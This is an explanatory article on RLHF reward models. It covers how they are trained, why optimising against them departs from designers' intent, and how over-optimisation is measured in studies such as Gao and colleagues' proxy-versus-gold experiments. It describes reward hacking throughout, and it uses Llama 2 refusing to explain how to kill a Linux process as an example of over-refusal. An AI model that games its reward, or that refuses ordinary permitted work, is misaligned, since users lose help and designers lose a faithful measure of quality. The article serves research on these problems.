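# Reward models as a specification for repeated fine-tuning, and how optimising against them departs from what designers intended

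## How a language model is tuned against a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the reply. After its initial training, a language model only continues text in the style of the web pages it learned from, so a company that wants it to answer users has to train it further. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly.

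*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work for deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to pretrained language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the whole range of requests users send.

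Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write that when a program can check a mathematical answer or test code, that check is now the standard source of reward, and that for open-ended tasks some developers have a language model grade each answer against a written rubric. They argue that preference reward models remain valuable for work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and no rubric fully captures it.

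### Demonstrations and comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues ran a project at OpenAI that is close to the company's task. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who wrote example replies. The researchers then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Further training changes one copy of the resulting model, called the policy. Another copy, the reference policy, stays frozen so that researchers can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

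Labellers next ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 judgements that one reply is better than another. Rankings are easier to get right than absolute scores, which people struggled to give consistently in early trials by Ziegler and colleagues. The judgements are still noisy. Two labellers in the OpenAI project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

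### The reward model

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model, removed its final layer (which predicts the next word) and trained the rest to output a single number instead. They used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

The labellers never supplied a number, though, only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links the two. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

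$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}.$$

Suppose a user asks how to cancel an order, and two candidate replies score 2 and 1. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first reply. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

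Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the recorded choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first reply and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together, and enough such cases reverse their order.

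The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Scores of 102 and 101 also imply 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare replies to the same prompt.

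### The objective and its ideal solution

In the last stage, the policy writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Christiano and colleagues judged it too expensive to have people supply the reward directly, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. But without human labels, nothing in this stage corrects the reward model if it is wrong.

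Raising the score without restraint goes badly. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text from it even in a simple task, continuing a passage in a positive tone. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, one samples replies from the tuned policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 nats before tuning; at 1 nat, the policy's replies are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were before tuning.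 The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution. At the best policy, no shift of probability from one reply to another can bring a gain, which requires $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ to have the same value for every reply. Solving for $\pi$ gives

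$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) contains a full proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well.

In a toy example of the effect of $\beta$, the reference policy gives only three replies to the cancelled-order question: A, with probability 60% and score 0; B, with probability 30% and score 1; and C, with probability 10% and score 2.

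| | A | B | C | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply among those the reference policy could already produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The arbitrary constant in the scores has no effect, because it multiplies every reply's weight equally and $Z(x)$ absorbs it. But if the reward model overrates one particular reply by a single point, the ideal policy makes that reply's probability relative to the others too high by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, and by a factor of about 22,000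 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The derivation does not depend on where the scores come from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for human-preference rewards and for rewards from a checking program. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the formula to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

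### Three ways to pursue a high score

No one can list every possible reply and reweight it, so practical algorithms only approximate the ideal solution.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples replies and compares the reward of each with the reward predicted by a second network, the value model. It then makes the replies that scored better than predicted more probable, in small steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt. It makes replies above that average more probable and those below it less probable. Best-of-n samples n replies from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the network's weights.

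Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that PPO's small steps keep the policy close to a recent version of itself, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy it started from. The small steps slow the policy's movement away from the reference policy but don't limit how far it can eventually move.

For best-of-n, researchers can calculate the distance without running anything. Suppose no two replies have the same score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's replies that score below a given one. Keeping the best of n multiplies that reply's probability by $n u^{n-1}$, so replies near the top gain and the rest lose. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the replies that survive gives

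$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 minus 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. The distance grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where it is still only about 10 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound. In the toy case, even with unlimited samples, best-of-n can at most return reply C every time, which is 2.3 nats from the reference policy, yet the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The formula should be close to exact when replies run to hundreds of words and each one is very improbable.

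### Standing in for people

Ouyang and colleagues had good evidence that the whole procedure works, because labellers preferred the replies of their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the tuned policy and training a new reward model on them.

Measuring quality *during* tuning is much harder. The proxy reward, the score the policy is trained to raise, is easy to record at every step, but assessing true quality requires people to judge the replies. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeller hours just to collect the training comparisons for their summariser. Plotting true quality against KL requires new human judgements at many points along many runs, and each point needs a great many because neighbouring points differ little in quality.

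Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labelling by using a reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, of which they held back a tenth for testing. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. Since the gold model can score any reply, they could plot proxy and gold reward side by side throughout optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used the same method in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to study the repeated cycle, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a policy of 410 million.

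Researchers used programs in place of human labellers before the practice had a name. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their Atari and robot experiments with a program that always preferred the clip that had earned more points in the underlying task. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of Amazon reviews as a mock labeller, and found that training on 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices produced a policy nearly as good as training directly on its scores.

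A gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judges. It is more consistent than any group of people. Gao and colleagues always marked the reply with the higher gold score as better, however small the margin, while the human labellers behind that gold model disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. It also makes errors, because it is itself a reward model. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements had not been used in training, the models predicted 69.6% of their choices. The gap between proxy and gold reward therefore measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, but doesn't show how far the large one departs from the people it replaces.

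## In what sense a reward model specifies what designers want

A specification is a standard that determines how well a piece of work meets its requirements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*(x,y)$ for how good reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is by the designers' own standards, and $r(x,y)$ for the score used in training. A reward is misspecified whenever $r$ ranks replies in a different order from $r^*$. A correct specification therefore ranks every pair of replies as the designers would.

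A reward model is a complete specification because it returns a number for any text. It is much harder to establish that the specification is correct, because nobody has written down $r^*$, the reward function the designers intend.

Some rewards come instead from a rule that a program can check, such as "answer without the letter u". Anyone who reads the program knows exactly what earns the reward, and can guess what shortcuts a policy might take to earn it. The program doesn't check anything else, including whether the answer is true. Checkers for more serious tasks have similar gaps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that graders for mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. But a programmer can find many of these gaps by reading the checker.

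Because a reward model learns from people's choices, it can respond to qualities no one can define, such as tact, clarity or a well-judged level of detail. But the information about what it rewards is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can read it directly. The only practical way to find out is to feed in replies and look at the scores.

Where a rule exists, reward models are also a poor substitute for it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested them on prompts with instructions like the one about the letter u. Each prompt came with four replies, only one of which obeyed the instruction, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model picked the correct reply 66.3% of the time, and 14 of the 21 leading models in their results did so less than half the time.

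### From wishes to a fitted network

Developers turn what they want into a reward model in four steps: they write instructions for labellers, sample replies, collect the labellers' choices between them, and train a network to fit those choices. Each step can lose part of what the developers intended. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* cites a well-known failure in Llama 2, Meta's chat model, which refused to tell a user how to "kill a Linux process", the ordinary term for stopping a program. Nobody outside Meta can say what caused the refusal, but a hypothetical history shows how it could have happened.

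Suppose the designers want a model that refuses to help with violence and answers everything else. They instruct labellers to put safety first when it conflicts with helpfulness, but don't convey their own sense of when the two conflict. A labeller who has never used Linux then sees a request to kill a process, can't tell that it is harmless, and prefers a refusal to the correct command. A knowledgeable labeller would do better here, though a persuasive wrong answer can mislead even an expert. The sample of prompts contains many requests to hurt people and almost no other technical uses of "kill", so few comparisons correct the mistake. The network could fit the labellers' choices by scoring refusals of violent requests highly, or by scoring refusals highly whenever the request contains "kill", and nothing in the data favours the first pattern.

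Designers couldn't tell from the finished model's refusal which step went wrong, and each step needs a different fix. Better instructions for labellers don't help if the training data lacks a kind of prompt, and a larger reward model reproduces a labeller's mistake more faithfully.

Fitting a single score also combines qualities that designers would keep separate, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, which can give very different replies the same score. In their example, a flawed reward model gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal scores.

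### What the comparisons leave open

Even with careful labellers and a perfect fit, comparisons determine only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt, so no score marks the point at which a reply becomes acceptable. If every candidate reply to a medical question is dangerous, the least dangerous one still scores highest. A developer who wants the system to give no answer when every candidate falls below some standard has to get that standard from other data.

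The gap between two replies' scores measures how reliably people agree, which is different from how much the choice matters. If 99% of labellers prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 4.6. If only 60% prefer a reply with the correct drug dose, because the others miss the error, the gap is 0.4. A policy trained on these scores gains about eleven times as much from fixing the spelling as from correcting the dose. If labellers are unanimous, the data place no upper limit on the gap, because widening it always improves the fit. Its size then depends on details such as when training stops.

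Pooling labellers' choices also hides whether they disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers like brief replies and 40% like detailed ones. The resulting reward gap of 0.4 in favour of brevity would be the same if every labeller were unsure and chose the brief reply six times in ten. A single compromise may suit everyone if labellers are unsure, but it overrules a large minority if they disagree. Tuning then exaggerates the majority's lead. Under the ideal solution with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that started with brief and detailed replies equally likely would end up giving brief ones 98% of the time.

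Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. If three equal-sized groups rank three replies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which matches no group's ranking.

Reward models can also encode preferences that nobody has. Malik and colleagues tested reward models partly on questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on these questions. A slight, accidental preference for "red" is harmless in a ranking, but under strong optimisation it produces a policy that always answers "red".

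The largest gap in the data is replies unlike any that labellers compared. The reward model still scores these replies by extrapolating, and two reward models that agree on every training pair can extrapolate differently. This matters because the purpose of fine-tuning is to make the policy write replies it seldom wrote before.

### From accurate predictions to a safe target

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred reply the higher score. It's tempting to argue from high accuracy to safety as follows:

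1. Labellers' held-out choices reflect what the designers want.
2. A reward model that predicts those choices will also rank the replies that the policy writes during tuning.
3. If it ranks nearly all of them correctly, its few mistakes can do little harm.
4. If it ranks them correctly, training on its scores will improve the policy.

So an accurate reward model is a safe target.

Lambert and Calandra put reward models' accuracy at 60–75% at most in practice. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the labels, since labellers often disagree with each other. But the argument would have problems even if accuracy were far higher.

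For the reasons above, labellers' choices can differ from what the designers want. If labellers preferred the refusal to answer the Linux question, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would score the refusal higher too.

Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can fail to carry over to the policy's own replies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of people. They trained some on pairs of replies written by the policy, others on UltraFeedback, a public collection of replies by other models, and the rest on mixtures of the two. The model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The model trained only on the policy's replies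 ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who tested both on UltraFeedback would therefore have chosen the one that was less accurate on the replies the policy writes at the start of tuning. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' replies but not on the policy's were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

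Even rare mistakes in a reward model can do harm, because optimisation does not encounter them at random. It selects replies with high scores, including those whose scores are inflated by mistake. Suppose one reply in a thousand from the reference policy contains a fabricated citation, and the reward model ranks these replies above all others but makes no other errors. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the reward model's accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. Yet best-of-n with n = 1,000 will draw at least one such reply on 63% of prompts, and will return one whenever it does.

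*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) treats the general case. It uses regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, and proves that a sufficiently small average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises movement away from the reference policy. How small the error must be therefore depends on the data, so an accuracy figure alone can't show that regret will be low.

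Gradient-based training finds rare mistakes more slowly than best-of-n does. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that training on either of two reward functions produces nearly the same policy if the functions differ only on replies that are improbable enough at the start. This is because each reply's influence on training is proportional to its current probability. This protects against the fabricated citation, but the protection weakens with longer training. In their bound, the threshold below which a reply's starting probability must fall shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

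Correct rankings are not enough for training to work, because training also responds to the distance between scores, while accuracy depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues measure this distance by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two replies that the policy writes to the same prompt. If the variance is small, every likely reply earns about the same score, so training gets little signal about which replies to favour. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost everything wrongly, provided that it scores a single good reply far above the rest.

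To test this, Razin and colleagues took the model that stood in for people and squeezed its scores closer together without changing their order, so it remained perfectly accurate. Training on this version raised true reward more slowly than training on the flawed reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one flawed model even raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The negative correlation is partly due to including the artificial model in a small set, and Razin and colleagues note that the correlation with accuracy isn't always negative. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

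This result is about speed more than safety. With longer training against a flawed reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. With more accurate reward models, policies generally reached the same true reward while moving less from the reference policy. Accuracy is therefore useful, but a developer can't infer from it that a reward model is a safe target.

Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors can even help training. In one simulation, the best reply earned 1, a mediocre reply 0.8 and everything else −1. When the mediocre reply started out much more probable than the best, training made it more probable still and then stalled. Wrongly scoring the mediocre reply at −1 let the policy learn the best one directly. They found the same effect with rewards checked by a program. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to satisfy two constraints at once, and giving half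 credit for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Giving credit only for satisfying both could teach it both, as long as it occasionally did so at the start. Whether a reward is good therefore depends partly on the policy being trained.

### How well benchmarks predict results

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts on subjects from mathematics to safety, apply the accuracy test. They would be very useful if a higher score meant a better model after fine-tuning, because testing a reward model in a full training run takes a lot of compute.

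A reward model largely specifies what designers want when it is used for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 replies from the same policy. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose. This makes sense, because best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the replies, and the policy never changes. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

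The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The poor ones had low scores, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers failed to improve the policy because they were built from a different line of models than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

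Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which tested an earlier generation of models, found that top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't always produce better chat models, and that susceptibility to hacking mattered more. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's replies longer, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept their length stable. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each of two reward models with comparable benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

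Shang and colleagues tried to fix the accuracy measure by ignoring ranking mistakes that would hardly affect training, namely those in which every rejected reply scores below the policy's current average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, the adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

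Some benchmarks predict the results of tuning better than others. Scores on *CARE*, a test of cultural awareness from *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accounted for more than 60% of the variation in results after tuning with 17 reward models, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Benchmarks probably predict better when they closely match the intended use, but a developer then needs a new one for each use.

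Lambert and Calandra call the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise the reward, and evaluate the result with separate tests. Mathematically, these three objectives need not agree, yet engineers commonly take a rising reward to mean the model is improving. Direct preference optimisation removes one possible source of mismatch because it does not use a separate reward model, but developers must still choose the preference data and the tests.

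### Could any imperfect proxy be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a designer could choose an imperfect proxy reward that can be optimised to any degree without lowering the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward, and unhackable if no change would.

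Suppose users ask how to cancel an order. One policy always gives the right procedure, one always admits that it doesn't know, and one always gives a wrong procedure. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but the proxy assigns 2, 0 and 0 because it doesn't distinguish an admission of ignorance from a wrong answer. The proxy is still unhackable among these three policies, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

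However, a language model can mix different kinds of reply. A fourth policy might guess and be right a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 on both measures, so moving from always admitting ignorance to guessing raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Ranking the replies correctly would not fix this. If the proxy gave admissions 0.1, it would order all three kinds of reply correctly and have perfect accuracy, but guessing would still earn a higher expected proxy reward than admitting ignorance.

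Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are normally hackable. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. When a policy writes a single reply, this is because its expected reward is the average of the replies' scores, weighted by their probabilities, and small changes to the policy can shift probability between any reply and any mixture of others. The proxy and the true reward rank the results of all such shifts the same way only if the gaps between the replies' scores are in the same proportion under both.

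The theorem covers all policies, while training visits only some. Skalse and colleagues partly address this difference by showing that the theorem still holds for only those policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward, or only those that nearly always take the same action. It does not hold for a finite set of policies. For example, suppose a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. If its reward leaves out one room, the proxy is unhackable. If it leaves out two, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the one rewarded room than for cleaning both of the others.

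The rest of the reply is stronger, and Skalse and colleagues largely accept it. They call their definition "arguably too strict" because it covers any conflict between the proxy and true rewards, including conflicts that training would almost never reach. A policy learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice. Shang and colleagues' result on improbable replies supports the same point for training runs of limited length.

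*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and it counts optimising such a proxy as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the policy can learn the right cancellation procedure, optimising the proxy in the example does not count as hacking, because it leads to the right answer every time.

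The proxy fails as a target on questions that the policy can't answer. Suppose the reference policy admits ignorance on 80% of them and guesses on the rest, and a quarter of its guesses are right. Proxy and true reward then have a correlation of 0.58 across its replies. Optimising the proxy makes the policy guess every time, which raises the proxy from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.5. The same scores can therefore be a safe target for some questions and a harmful one for others, depending on what the policy can do.

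Skalse and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is better treated as an aid to finding a good policy than as a specification to optimise. They recommend training against it in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. Designers then have to measure how far training can safely go.

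## How over-optimisation is measured

To learn how far training can safely go, researchers tune a policy past the point where a developer would want to stop, recording both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Both usually rise at first. Over-optimisation is the stage when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical example from medical questions, with grades against written rubrics as the proxy. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

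### Overfitting and plateaus

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a network improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same kind. A reward model can overfit its comparisons, and a policy can overfit its training prompts, but over-optimisation can happen without either. The reward model doesn't change during tuning, so its accuracy on held-out comparisons stays the same, and the policy's proxy reward can rise even on prompts that weren't used in training. Testing on held-out data from the same source, the usual check for overfitting, therefore misses over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that wasn't used to tune the policy.

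Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample, and the aim is to perform well beyond that sample.

On a plateau, the gold reward stops rising while the proxy reward keeps rising. Further training then wastes compute but does no harm, whereas over-optimisation makes the policy worse. A developer can't distinguish a plateau from over-optimisation by the size of the gap between the two rewards, because the gap widens in both cases. It can also widen while the policy is still improving, if the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy.

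An imperfect proxy does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-n picks the same replies as it would with the true reward, so drawing more samples can't lower their average quality. With other proxies, the true reward may fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best value of n.

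### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the whole curve, using their 6-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller proxies trained on its labels. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on demonstrations from OpenAI's labellers. The researchers optimised it with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and separately with best-of-n.

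So that the reward models could be compared, each model's scores were shifted to give the starting policy an average of zero, and the gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They averaged the results over many prompts, because a single prompt gives an erratic curve. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy kept the following replies:

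| n | Reply kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n grows, because best-of-n always keeps the reply with the highest proxy score. The gold score for the riddle rises, falls and rises again. It is also higher for the pothole than for the correct answer, a sponge. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a much smoother curve that rose and later declined.

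### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues found a formula for the average gold reward under each method. Both formulas use $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL behaves like a squared distance, in that doubling a small change to the policy roughly quadruples it, so $d$ behaves like an ordinary distance. With $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to the data, the formulas are

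$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The expression in brackets is the average gain per unit of distance. It falls linearly with $d$ for best-of-n, but only logarithmically for reinforcement learning. The constants differ between the two methods and also depend on the reward model and its data.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several candidates, not by deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, because its slope there is infinite. A version with $\log(1+d)$ in place of $\log d$ avoids this but was much worse at predicting results at larger distances.

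The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The extension was smaller than the increase in n suggests, since $d$ grew by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they checked whether curves fitted to the early data predicted the later data, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

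The distances for best-of-n are approximate because the formula gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely reply. At n = 60,000, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no reply has a probability above about one in 70 billion. A short reply such as "A sponge" is more probable than that, so the true distance may be shorter than the plotted one on prompts with brief answers.

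Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$. The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall, so it gives developers no obvious sign that the gold reward has peaked.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so

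$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

A caption in Gao and colleagues' paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score, but $a/2b$ is the distance at which the score peaks. The gain falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, at twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = a/b - 1$. Putting this back into the formula leaves $b$ inside the brackets, so

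$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}.$$

The gain disappears when $\log d = a/b$, at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its KL.

For reinforcement learning, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ are convenient illustrative values, not fitted ones. With these values, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and returns to zero when $d = e^2$, at 54.6 nats.

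| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 36 | 54.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 |

The top of the curve is broad, so a developer needs only a rough idea of where the peak is. Under the reinforcement learning formula, stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the peak gain, and stopping at double the ideal KL loses about 8%, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The losses are larger under the best-of-n formula, at 9% and 17%.

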